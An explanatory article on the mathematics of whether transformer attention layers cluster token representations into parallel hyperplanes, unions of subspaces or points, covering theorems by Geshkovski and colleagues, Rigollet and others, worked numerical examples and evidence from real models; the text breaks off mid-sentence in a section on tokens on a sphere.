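# Do transformer attention layers cluster tokens into low-dimensional subspaces?

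## What does it mean for tokens to cluster into subspaces?

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors and revises those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. The input is split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, for images, small patches. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The original transformer used 512 dimensions, while Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model, uses 4,096.

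Some mathematicians have proved that attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, pulls these points towards a few flat sheets in a simplified transformer. Other researchers have designed attention layers to sort tokens into several low-dimensional subspaces, and others look for such structure in trained models. They all write about clusters and subspaces, but they often mean different arrangements of points, and sometimes different points.

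### Inside a transformer layer

The vector that stands for one token at a given layer is its token representation (papers also write "hidden state" or "activation"). A layer changes it twice, each time by adding something:

xᵢ → xᵢ + Attention(X)ᵢ

xᵢ → xᵢ + FFN(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, X is the set of all n token vectors in the sequence, and FFN is a feed-forward network. Each layer only adds its output to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus all the layer outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

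Attention is the only step in which one token affects another. It uses three matrices, Q (query), K (key) and V (value), which training sets and which all tokens share. For each pair of tokens the layer computes a weight, and token i then receives a weighted average:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxₖ⟩)

Attention(X)ᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Vxⱼ

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. Q and K determine how much weight token i gives to token j, and V determines what token j passes on. The division makes the weights for each token sum to one. β controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. Vaswani and colleagues set it to one over the square root of the number of entries in a query vector, because vectors with many entries otherwise produce very large dot products and training stalls. They use Q, K and V for the lists of query,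 key and value vectors and W for the learned matrices, whereas the mathematical literature mostly uses Q, K and V for the matrices. In GPT-type models a mask also limits the sums to j ≤ i, so a token receives nothing from later tokens.

Most of the clustering theory builds on the intuition that averaging brings points together, but whether attention does so can depend on whether one discounts the tokens' length. Take two tokens in the plane, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), with β = 1 and with Q, K and V all equal to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Each token gives itself a weight of 0.73 and the other 0.27. Adding the weighted average to each token moves them to (1.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 1.73). The angle between them shrinks from 90 to about 72 degrees, but the distance between them grows from 1.41 to 2.07 because both vectors become longer. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field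 Dynamics of Transformers*, discounts length by keeping every token on a sphere, while Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, divide out the growth that V causes.

Real layers run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own Q, K and V and works in a smaller space (64 dimensions for each of the eight heads in the original transformer). An output matrix then maps the results back to full width, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to each head adding its own contribution to the residual stream. Each head therefore writes into a small fixed subspace, whatever the text. This follows from the architecture, so it would be true even with random weights.

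The feed-forward network maps each token x separately to FFN(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry.

The remaining component is normalisation, which keeps vectors from growing or shrinking out of control. LayerNorm, the original version, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes the resulting geometry. After the subtraction, the entries sum to zero, so the vector is at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1). The division then gives it length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For example, (4, 1, 1) first becomes (2, −1, −1) and then roughly (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), whose length is √3. LayerNorm on its own therefore puts every token in the same (d − 1)-dimensional subspace, so we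 learn nothing about attention from finding tokens there.

Newer models mostly use RMSNorm, which Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, describe as the de facto standard. It fixes the length of the vector but does not subtract the mean. The place of the normalisation has also changed. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the residual stream itself after each addition, whereas GPT and Llama models normalise only the copy that enters a layer and leave the stream free to grow. Before a learned rescaling of the entries, RMSNorm sends (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5) all to (1, 1), so these three points on a line in the residual stream become a single point at the entrance to the next layer.

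### Subspaces with and without the origin

A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin. An affine subspace, or flat, is a linear subspace S shifted by an offset x₀:

A = x₀ + S = {x₀ + s : s in S}

An affine subspace A is a linear subspace S shifted by a fixed vector. *Is an Affine Constraint Needed for Affine Subspace Clustering?* (You, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls S the direction subspace of A and defines the dimension of A as the dimension of S. Every linear subspace is affine, with a shift of zero. An affine subspace is linear exactly when it contains the origin.

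A hyperplane is an affine subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and codimension is the number of dimensions missing. In three dimensions, the points at height 1 form a hyperplane, which has codimension 1, while the vertical line of points (2, 5, t) has dimension 1 and codimension 2. In a real model with a 4,096-dimensional space, a hyperplane has 4,095 dimensions, so a token that settles on one is fixed in a single direction and can still vary in all the others. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens in their idealised model approach at most three parallel hyperplanes, which are not "low-dimensional" in the everyday sense.

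Two affine subspaces of equal dimension are parallel when they have the same direction subspace. If they are distinct, at least one of them must miss the origin. Viro (2020) gives a short argument for this in *Advanced Linear Algebra*. Suppose v + U and w + U share a point. Then v + u₁ = w + u₂ for some u₁ and u₂ in U, so v − w = u₂ − u₁ also lies in U, and shifting U by v or by w gives the same set. Parallel affine subspaces of equal dimension therefore either coincide or never meet. Linear subspaces all contain the origin, so two parallel ones of equal dimension must coincide. This is why a theorem about several parallel clusters has to be about affine subspaces.

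### Four claims under one word

If we distinguish offsets from directions, "tokens cluster into subspaces" can mean any of the following. In the table, μₖ is the offset of cluster k, and S and Sₖ are linear subspaces.

| Claim | Where cluster k lies | Offsets | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel subspaces | μₖ + S | differ | shared |
| Union of linear subspaces | Sₖ | none | differ |
| Local affine regions | μₖ + Sₖ | differ | differ |
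| One shared subspace | S, with no separate clusters | none | shared |

In a simple example of parallel subspaces, one cluster contains the points (−1, −2), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 3) on one vertical line, and the other contains (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 4) on another. The first coordinate identifies the cluster and the second is free. Distance is a poor guide to cluster membership here, because (−1, 3) is 2.2 units from (1, 4), in the other cluster, but 5 units from (−1, −2), in its own. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) uses the same two lines to warn about enlarging affine subspaces to linear ones. This is always possible by adding the origin and one dimension, but here it turns both lines into the whole plane, so they no longer distinguish the clusters.

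In a union of linear subspaces every cluster passes through the origin and only the directions differ. The two axes of the plane will do: (2, 0), (−3, 0) and (0.5, 0) belong to one cluster, (0, 1), (0, −2) and (0, 4) to the other. Again (0.5, 0) is much closer to (0, 1) than to (−3, 0). Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, assume this arrangement and add noise. A token of cluster k is then

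z = Uₖa + Σⱼ≠ₖ Uⱼeⱼ

where the columns of Uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the k-th subspace, a holds the token's coordinates there, and the eⱼ are small random components in the other subspaces. If the first subspace is the floor of a room and the second the vertical axis, (3, −1, 0.1) is a noisy member of the first and (0.1, −0.2, 4) of the second. Their attention layer adds to each token a weighted average of similar tokens, taken within its own subspace. This enlarges the token's main component, so the noise becomes smaller in proportion.

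They support the model with findings that a token representation in a trained language model is roughly a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. Each choice of features spans its own subspace, so these sums do lie in a union of subspaces. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of subspaces is huge. With 1,000 independent features, ten of them active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subspaces, and most would never contain a token. The claim that a transformer sorts tokens into a handful of subspaces is far stronger than what these findings show.

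Local affine regions differ in both respects. In three dimensions, (−2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1) lie on a line that runs left to right at height 1, while (0, −1, −1), (0, 2, −1) and (0, 4, −1) lie on a line that runs front to back at height −1. The lines are skew, meaning they are not parallel and never cross. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model of this form, a mixture of factor analyzers, to activations from language models. In this model, each activation is a region's centre plus a move along that region's own few directions, plus noise. A good fit does not show that gaps separate the regions, because many short straight segments can also closely follow a circle, which has no clusters.

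The last claim is that all the tokens lie in one low-dimensional subspace. This claim is about dimension and only loosely about clustering. For example, the points (1, 2, 0), (−3, 1, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (4, −1, 0) all lie in the plane where the third coordinate is zero, but they form no groups. The claim follows from the others when the clusters are few and low-dimensional because, by a bound from You and colleagues, n flats always fit inside a flat whose dimension is at most the sum of theirs plus n − 1. Twenty ten-dimensional regions therefore need at most 219 dimensions, but a thousand, the smallest number that Shafran and colleagues fit, could span an entire 4,096-dimensional space. The other claims don't follow from this one, because points in a low-dimensional subspace may be spread evenly over it.

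Ordinary point clusters are the zero-dimensional case. A flat of dimension zero is a single point μₖ, so tokens that gather at (1, 1) and at (4, 0) form two "parallel" clusters with no free directions. Rigollet gives a theorem of this type in which all tokens end up at a single point of the sphere from almost any starting positions.

The difference matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what a trained network computes, because the geometry determines whether directions, regions or subspaces are the right units of description. The field's most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks every activation into directions that are the same across the whole space. Shafran and colleagues argue that this scatters a many-sided concept over directions with no visible link between them.

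### Which vectors?

Each of these claims still needs a set of vectors to be about, and the literature uses three.

The theorems about attention concern the tokens of one prompt at one layer, whose vectors act on each other through the weights Pᵢⱼ. In the model of Geshkovski and colleagues, the starting tokens determine where the clusters lie, so a different prompt may produce different clusters. Fifty tokens span at most fifty dimensions, even if their vectors are random, so the dimension measured in a single prompt should be compared with the number of tokens rather than with the dimension of the whole space, which might be 4,096.

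Interpretability researchers usually pool activations from many texts. Shafran and colleagues trained each of their models on 100 million activations from a fixed layer. Tokens from separate prompts never enter the same attention sum, so attention cannot have moved them closer to each other. If they form a group, it is because the same trained weights map similar inputs to similar activations. One region in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, centres on the token "National" in its various uses. The tokens of a single prompt may well be scattered over many such regions, and a tight cluster within one prompt need not match any region in the pooled activations.

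The third set is the attention outputs before they are added to the residual stream. These vectors are changes in the tokens' positions, and they can lie in a low-dimensional subspace even when the positions do not. Suppose two tokens sit at (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 5), and attention adds (1, 2, 0) to the first and (−3, 1, 0) to the second. Both additions are horizontal, so the tokens move to (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, 5) and keep their different heights. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of this kind in trained language models. By its measure, attention outputs use about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, while the residual stream uses about 90 per cent.

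## Why would attention push tokens towards a few parallel hyperplanes?

Geshkovski and colleagues treat the tokens of a transformer as moving particles. Their transformer has one attention head, the same Q, K and V in every layer, and no feed-forward network or normalisation. A real layer adds the whole attention output to each token at once. They add a small fraction Δt of it, use correspondingly more layers, and let Δt shrink to zero. Depth then becomes a continuous time t, and token i moves with velocity

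dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Vxⱼ

In these attention dynamics, the weights Pᵢⱼ are those of ordinary attention, with β absorbed into Q and K. The theorems describe where the tokens are after a very long time, which corresponds to a very deep network.

### Removing the growth

Most tokens in this model grow without bound. Suppose each token attended only to itself, so that dx/dt = Vx. The solution is x(t) = exp(tV)x(0), which is easiest to understand through the eigenvectors of V. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector φ that V only rescales, so that Vφ = λφ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Then exp(tV) multiplies φ by e^(λt), so if λ = 1, a token along φ is about 148 times as long at t = 5 as at the start.

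This still happens when the tokens attend to each other. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that when Q, K and V are all the identity, the distance between any two tokens never decreases. Every token moves in the direction in which the function f(x) = log Σⱼ exp(⟨x, xⱼ⟩) rises fastest. This function is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl), so two points climbing it this way cannot get closer together. The two tokens in the earlier example moved apart in the same way.

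If there are clusters, they can therefore only be clusters relative to the overall growth. To find them, Geshkovski and colleagues undo the growth that V would cause on its own and study the rescaled tokens

zᵢ(t) = exp(−tV)xᵢ(t)

Differentiating the factor exp(−tV) produces an extra term −Vzᵢ. The weights of token i sum to one, so this term fits inside the sum:

dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V(zⱼ − zᵢ)

Pᵢⱼ = exp(⟨Q exp(tV)zᵢ, K exp(tV)zⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(⟨Q exp(tV)zᵢ, K exp(tV)zₖ⟩)

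The weights are the same numbers as before, since xᵢ = exp(tV)zᵢ, but the velocity now depends on differences between rescaled tokens. When V is the identity, each rescaled token moves toward a weighted average of all of them. The weights contain exp(tV) twice, so the same arrangement of rescaled tokens gives sharper attention over time.

The effect appears even in one dimension. Let Q = K = V = 1, so that Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(e^(2t)zᵢzⱼ), and place four rescaled tokens at −1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The table below shows how the token at 0.2 distributes its attention at t = 0 and, in the last column, at t = 2 if the tokens have the same positions.

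| Position of token j | Weight at t = 0 | Weight at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.196 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.249 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.264 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.996 |

At t = 0 the weighted average is 0.278, so the token at 0.2 moves right at a speed of only about 0.08. At t = 2 the average is 0.998 and the speed is about 0.80, almost straight towards the token at 1. By then the factor e^(2t) has grown from 1 to about 55. The original tokens are now 7.4 times as far from the origin, so a dot product between two of them is 7.4², or about 55, times as large.

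The outer tokens, by contrast, move inwards at t = 0, the one at −1 at a speed of 0.58 and the one at 1 at 0.43, so the whole group contracts. At t = 2 each of them attends almost entirely to itself and stops moving. In their October 2023 slides, Geshkovski and colleagues describe these as two timescales, in which the cloud of tokens first shrinks and then, once e^(2t) is very large, each token moves towards the token that matches it best. They call the tokens that attract the others "leaders".

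As a result, the attention matrix, whose entries are the weights Pᵢⱼ, becomes very simple. In the example at t = 2, its first row is almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0), because the token at −1 attends to itself, and the other three rows are close to (0, 0, 0, 1). Geshkovski and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in one dimension when V and QK are positive and no two tokens start in the same place. Every row, with at most one exception, converges to a row with a single 1, in the column of the leftmost or rightmost token, and zeros elsewhere. The exceptional row belongs to a token that stays near the origin, and it can converge to any mixture of the two. For almost all starting positions, the limiting matrix is Boolean, meaning that it contains only zeros and ones, and has rank 1 or 2 however many tokens there are. The convergence is doubly exponential, as expected from an exponential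 inside an exponential. Their simulations in 10, 40 and 80 dimensions show a similar pattern, but the proof covers only one dimension.

### At most three hyperplanes

In more dimensions V may stretch some directions faster than others. Order its eigenvalues by absolute value, |λ₁| ≥ |λ₂| ≥ … ≥ |λ_d|, and let φ₁ be an eigenvector for λ₁, the leading eigenvalue. Geshkovski and colleagues call (Q, K, V) a good triple if it meets two conditions:

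- λ₁ is real, positive and simple, so that λ₁ > |λ₂|.
- ⟨Qφ₁, Kφ₁⟩ > 0.

Under the first condition, one direction outgrows all the others. Under the second, a token that points along φ₁ attends more to tokens that point the same way than to tokens that point the opposite way.

Their Theorem 4.2 then states that, for any starting tokens, the distance from each rescaled token to one of at most three parallel hyperplanes tends to zero. This limit of three doesn't depend on the number of tokens or the dimension of the space.

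The proof follows a single coordinate. Write each rescaled token as a combination of V's eigenvectors and let uᵢ be the amount of φ₁ in token i. (If V lacks a full set of eigenvectors, a small change to the argument repairs it.) The equation for z gives

duᵢ/dt = λ₁ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(uⱼ − uᵢ)

which is the one-dimensional example again, apart from the weights. A token with the largest u can only be pulled down and a token with the smallest u can only be pulled up. The largest value therefore falls towards some limit b and the smallest rises towards some limit a.

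The weights still depend on all the coordinates, and most of the work lies in showing that the others stop mattering. Let c = ⟨Qφ₁, Kφ₁⟩. The exponent that determines how much token i attends to token j is

c·e^(2λ₁t)·uᵢuⱼ + a remainder no larger than C·e^((λ₁+|λ₂|)t)

for some constant C. Both parts grow, but the first grows faster because λ₁ is larger than |λ₂|. If λ₁ = 1 and |λ₂| = 0.5, the advantage of the first part has grown by a factor of 148 at t = 10 and of 22,000 at t = 20.

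If a token's u stays positive and does not drift to zero, the product uᵢuⱼ is largest for the tokens with the largest u, so they soon receive nearly all of its attention. Geshkovski and colleagues show that at late times, as long as such a token's u lies between ε and b − ε, it increases at a rate of at least λ₁ε/2n, where n is the number of tokens and ε can be any small positive number. It must therefore reach b − ε, and since ε is arbitrary, u converges to b. By the same argument, a token whose u stays negative converges to a. Otherwise u tends to 0, so the three hyperplanes are u = a, u = 0 and u = b.

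The argument also shows when there are fewer hyperplanes. If every token starts with a positive u, the smallest value never falls below its positive starting point, so all the tokens end on the same hyperplane. Tokens can end on two hyperplanes only if some start with a positive u and others with a negative u.

The middle hyperplane, which passes through the origin, needs a delicate balance. In the one-dimensional model with three tokens at −1, 0 and 1, the token at 0 has a dot product of zero with every token, so it attends equally to both sides and never moves. If it started at 0.01 instead, it would at first attend almost equally to both ends. But at t = 3, if all three tokens were still in place, it would give the token at 1 about 3,000 times as much weight as the token at −1. In the simulations the tokens typically gathered on two hyperplanes, and Geshkovski and colleagues expect the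 third only for exceptional starting positions.

One of these simulations places 40 tokens in the plane, with Q and K equal to the identity and V a random symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 1.35 and −0.07. The leading eigenvector, φ₁, points along (0.76, 0.65). Hyperplanes in the plane are lines, and the tokens gathered on parallel lines perpendicular to φ₁. The lines are perpendicular to φ₁ because V is symmetric. In general, the hyperplanes are parallel to the remaining eigenvectors, which can be at any angle to φ₁.

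The theorem does not restrict how tokens move along the hyperplane, and they need not settle there. If an eigenvalue is negative, the equation for the corresponding coordinate has the opposite sign, so tokens move away from the average of the others. In the simulation, they spread ever farther along the lines. If all eigenvalues are real and nonnegative, the rescaled tokens stay within a bounded region.

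In the theorem, a token becomes a leader because it has an extreme coordinate along φ₁, regardless of its meaning. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest that leaders are the tokens that carry the most information in a sentence, and they refer to the attention patterns that Vaswani and colleagues showed.

### What happens to the original tokens

The hyperplanes exist in the rescaled coordinates, and a transformer doesn't compute those. To see what the result implies for the vectors themselves, multiply by exp(tV) again. The amount of φ₁ in the original token xᵢ is e^(λ₁t)uᵢ. For a token that does not end on the central hyperplane, uᵢ converges to a nonzero number, so this amount grows like e^(λ₁t). One of the lemmas behind Theorem 4.2 bounds the amount of every other eigenvector in xᵢ by a constant times e^(|λₖ|t). Relative to the first coordinate, each of the others is therefore at most

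constant × e^(−(λ₁ − |λ₂|)t)

which tends to zero. The direction of xᵢ converges to that of φ₁ if uᵢ has a positive limit and to that of −φ₁ if it has a negative one.

Every original token off the central hyperplane therefore ends up pointing in one of two opposite directions along a single line through the origin. In the two-dimensional simulation above, the bound on the ratio of the second coordinate to the first falls by a factor of about 600 between t = 0 and t = 5. A plot of the original tokens would show two groups moving apart in opposite directions. The two parallel lines appear only after the rescaling, which at t = 5 divides the coordinate along φ₁ by 854 and multiplies the other by 1.4.

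The subspace structure the theorem describes depends on whether the tokens are rescaled. The rescaled tokens z lie near parallel hyperplanes with d − 1 free dimensions each, while the directions of the original tokens x collapse onto a single line. This collapse is only in angle, because if V has a second positive eigenvalue, a token's distance from the line may keep growing, though more slowly than its length. Geshkovski and colleagues call the rescaling a mathematically justified surrogate for layer normalisation, but the likeness is limited. RMSNorm preserves a token's direction, whereas exp(−tV) shrinks some directions far more than others and enlarges those with negative eigenvalues. Applying RMSNorm without its learned rescaling to the late tokens of this model would place those off the central hyperplane near just two opposite points.

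*Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) reaches a closely related conclusion for a model with separate layers. When all tokens align, they point along the value matrix's principal eigenvector. Tokens can also form stable states in which they split between the two opposite directions. In an example with ten tokens in three dimensions, such a state survived a very small disturbance, but a larger one made two tokens switch direction and join the rest. The predictions about direction also held in a real transformer whose layers share weights.

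### Other value matrices

The limiting shape depends mostly on the value matrix V, and Geshkovski and colleagues have results for four kinds of V. In the table, "positive definite" means that ⟨Qx, Kx⟩ > 0 for every nonzero x.

| V | Condition on Q and K | Where the tokens go |
|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvalue positive and simple | ⟨Qφ₁, Kφ₁⟩ > 0 | At most three parallel hyperplanes |
| Identity | QᵀK positive definite | Boundary points of a polytope, or the origin |
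| λ times the identity on a subspace F, weaker on the complement G | QᵀK positive definite | Finitely many parallel copies of G |
| Minus the identity | QᵀK equal to the identity | The origin, without rescaling |

When V is the identity, all directions grow equally fast, so none dominates. Each rescaled token moves towards an average of the others, so the smallest polytope (a shape with flat faces and corners, such as a polygon or a cube) that contains them all can only shrink. This polytope therefore converges to a limiting polytope. By Theorem 3.1, each token converges either to a point on the boundary of this limit or to the origin.

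In the late phase, a token moves towards whatever it matches best, which determines where it can come to rest. With Q and K equal to the identity, a token can rest at w only if no corner v has a larger dot product with w than w has with itself. In a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), each corner meets this condition. So does the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) of one side, whose dot product is 0.5 both with itself and with each of the two nearest corners. But at (0.6, 0.4) the dot product is 0.6 with (1, 0) and only 0.52 with itself, so a token there moves on to the corner. This is why Geshkovski and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that almost every starting arrangement ends entirely at corners, as 40 tokens in three dimensions did in their simulation. There are usually far fewer corners than tokens, but there can be more than three, and the only known way to find the polytope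 for a typical input is to run the dynamics.

The third row of the table, Theorem 5.2, combines the two pictures. Here V multiplies every vector in a subspace F by the same positive number λ, and every eigenvalue on a complementary subspace G is smaller than λ in absolute value. The part of each token in F behaves as if V were the identity and converges to one of finitely many points, while the part in G is unconstrained. Each token therefore approaches one of finitely many affine subspaces parallel to G. For example, V = diag(1, 1, −½) acts as the identity on the first two coordinates. In a simulation with 40 tokens, a polygon formed in those two coordinates before t = 5 while the third coordinate diverged, so the tokens gathered on parallel lines, one for each occupied corner of the polygon.

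This also explains the number three. If F is a line, a polytope in F is a segment, so the only possible limits are its two endpoints and the origin.

When V is minus the identity, each token moves away from the tokens it attends to. A token always has a positive dot product with itself, so it attends to its own position and moves towards the origin. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that all the original tokens converge to zero, so every token ends up attending equally to every other. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The et al., 2025) extends this result to any symmetric QᵀK and QᵀKV⁻¹ where the first is positive definite and the second is negative definite. If QᵀKV⁻¹ is instead positive definite, distances between tokens, measured in a way adapted to that matrix, never decrease. In the paper's experiments, the collapse to zero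 hurt model performance. When tokens diverged, they formed a few groups, each moving in a common direction, and performance was often better.

### From one direction to many

A hyperplane fixes only one coordinate, but Geshkovski and colleagues conjecture that the tokens also settle in other directions. Their codimension conjecture (Conjecture 4.3) is that the rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel affine subspaces of codimension k, where k is the number of eigenvalues of V with positive real part. If V had 2,000 such eigenvalues in a 4,096-dimensional space, the subspaces would have 2,096 dimensions, compared with 4,095 for a hyperplane. If all the eigenvalues had positive real part, the tokens would approach at most three points.

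There is good reason to expect something of this kind, because for any real positive eigenvalue, the corresponding coordinate obeys the same kind of equation as u, so its largest value can only fall and its smallest can only rise. But the proof of Theorem 4.2 does not establish which tokens attract which once several are close to the same hyperplane. Their first coordinates are then nearly equal, so the leading term in the exponent no longer separates them, and the remainder that the proof could neglect may determine which token attracts the others.

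The evidence for the conjecture comes from simulations:

- With 40 tokens in three dimensions and a random V with eigenvalues 1.96, 0.25 and −0.22, there are two positive eigenvalues. The tokens converged in both of those directions and spread out along two parallel lines.
- With 256 tokens in 128 dimensions and random matrices, V being symmetric, 65 eigenvalues were positive. The coordinates along those 65 eigenvectors settled on fixed values, and the coordinates along the negative ones diverged rapidly. The limiting subspaces would then have 63 dimensions.
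- With 25 tokens in three dimensions, V had one leading real eigenvalue and a complex pair with positive real part. The tokens collapsed to two points, as codimension 3 requires. When the pair had a negative real part, they kept rotating within two planes.

As worded, however, the conjecture is too broad. Let Q, K and V be the identity in the plane and put four tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). By symmetry each keeps its direction, and its distance r from the origin satisfies dr/dt = r·tanh(r²/2). As r grows, tanh(r²/2) quickly approaches 1, and r then grows like e^t. The rescaled tokens therefore converge to four different points, but k = 2 here, so the conjecture would allow only three. The natural fix is to require a simple leading eigenvalue, as in Theorem 4.2, which the conjecture was meant to generalise.

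The question still seems to be open under that condition. Geshkovski and colleagues listed it as an unsolved problem in their October 2023 slides, and no proof or refutation appears to have followed. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which tokens lie on a sphere and attend only to earlier tokens.

### How much carries over to a real transformer?

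The eigenvalue condition is the easiest assumption to check. Geshkovski and colleagues examined ALBERT-xlarge-v2, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer, as their theory requires. They show that two of its 16 heads, heads 5 and 14, meet both conditions for a good triple, with ⟨Qφ₁, Kφ₁⟩ values of 1.31 and 0.67. Other heads fail at least one condition. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) examines the same model and finds that most heads have a real leading eigenvalue, but that some of these eigenvalues become negative during training. Geshkovski and colleagues expect the rescaled tokens to diverge when the leading eigenvalue is negative, and probably not to cluster when it is complex.

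These spectra are also hard to interpret because V in the dynamics corresponds, in a real layer, to the product of a head's value matrix and the output matrix. This product can have different eigenvalues from the value matrix alone.

For comparison, Geshkovski and colleagues drew random 128 × 128 matrices with independent, normally distributed entries. About 14 per cent had a positive, simple leading eigenvalue. A random matrix is as likely as its negative, so another 14 per cent must have a negative leading eigenvalue, and in the remaining 72 per cent or so the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair. If Q and K are random too, the second condition holds half the time, which leaves about 7 per cent of triples. The 14 per cent figure also falls to zero as the dimension grows, though very slowly. The assumption therefore fails for most random triples, although Geshkovski and colleagues call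 it generic. To justify it, they would have to show that trained matrices differ from random ones, and two heads of one model are weak evidence for that.

Fixed weights are a more serious restriction. Most transformers use different weight matrices in each layer, so the leading eigenvector also differs between layers. The proof relies on one direction outgrowing the others over the whole depth of the network. If different layers favour different directions, there may be no such direction, and the theorem does not cover that case.

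Real models also have a finite number of layers. Theorem 4.2 gives no rate of convergence, although Geshkovski and colleagues observe in simulations that most tokens cluster after a few layers. The number of layers needed depends on the size of the starting vectors, because larger vectors produce sharper attention from the start, and on the gap between the first two eigenvalues. If we treat each of 24 layers as one unit of time, a gap of 0.5 reduces the factor e^(−(λ₁ − |λ₂|)t) to about 0.000006, but a gap of 0.05 reduces it only to 0.30. In the second case, a trained network would run out of layers long before it neared the limit. Treating depth as continuous is a smaller worry, since Geshkovski and colleagues explain how the proofs extend to separate layers when the steps are small enough.

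The hyperplane theorem has not been proved for attention with several heads. In the 2026 analysis of separate layers, agreement among tokens again follows a principal eigenvector, but of a "layer matrix" instead of V. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) replaces the individual tokens with a Gaussian cloud and follows how the cloud's shape changes with depth. Where the dynamics converge, they usually flatten the cloud into a low-dimensional subspace, which is the counterpart of clustering for a finite set of tokens. But in some simulations with several heads, the cloud kept its full dimension and did not cluster. That behaviour seems to be specific to multi-head attention, which nearly all language models use.

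The feed-forward network can also change the outcome. Geshkovski and colleagues added a small one to the rescaled dynamics in three simulations. When it used a function that sets negative entries to zero, and didn't mix the coordinates, the tokens still ended on up to three hyperplanes. When it used the smooth function tanh instead, or mixed the coordinates with a random matrix, all the tokens seemed to collapse to the origin.

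Pham and colleagues come closest to testing the dynamics with normalisation and feed-forward layers restored. They trained a 24-layer language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and constrained its matrices to be positive or negative definite, as their theorems require. Without normalisation and feed-forward layers, the token vectors shrank or grew from layer to layer as the theory predicts. When they removed the same components from GPT-2, an ordinary pretrained model, its token vectors grew. With both components back in the constrained model, tokens in the later layers still moved in groups with similar directions. This result, from a model constrained to suit the theory, fits the alignment derived above better than it fits the hyperplanes, because a two-dimensional plot of trajectories cannot show whether tokens share one coordinate and vary freely in the rest.

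## What do normalisation, masking and repulsion do to the clusters?

The parallel hyperplanes appear only after a rescaling that no transformer computes. Real transformers control the growth of token vectors by normalising them. In most theorems about models that include this step, the tokens gather at points, and subspaces appear only for a limited time or for special value matrices.

### Tokens on a sphere

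Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, derive the model from RMSNorm. They leave out its learned rescaling of the entries because the scaling factors in ALBERT are nearly equal (mean 0.44, standard deviation 0.008). Every token then lies on the unit sphere.

Write aᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Vxⱼ for the attention output of token i. A layer adds a small step Δt·aᵢ and normalises the result. For small Δt the length of xᵢ + Δt·aᵢ is about 1 + Δt⟨xᵢ, aᵢ⟩, and dividing by it gives approximately

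xᵢ + Δt(aᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, aᵢ⟩xᵢ)

As Δt shrinks to zero, the token's velocity becomes

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, aᵢ⟩xᵢ

The subtracted term is the part of the attention output that points along the token itself and would only change its length. For the same tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 1 and with Q, K and V equal to the identity, the first token's output is (0.73, 0.27), and the subtraction leaves (0, 0.27). Each token therefore turns towards the other at about 15 degrees per unit of time, whereas without normalisation the two moved apart.

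This equation describes the original transformer. For GPT and Llama models, which normalise only the copy of each token that enters a layer, Rigollet shows that the directions of the tokens obey the same equation, except that each token's turning speed is divided by its length. Once the tokens point in nearly the same direction, every layer adds a vector of length about 1 in that direction, so their lengths grow in proportion to t and they turn ever more slowly. If all the tokens start at equal angles to each other, the gap between their cosine similarity and 1 shrinks like e^(−2t) in the original design and like 1/t² in the newer one. At t = 10 these factors are about 0.000000002 and 0.01, so although the final cluster is the same, a newer model of realistic depth stops much further from it.

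### One cluster in the end

When Q, K and V are the identity and there are at least three dimensions, almost every starting arrangement of tokens ends in a single cluster. Rigollet states this for any finite number of tokens and any β ≥ 0. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the starting positions are random.

The proof uses an energy, which for β > 0 is

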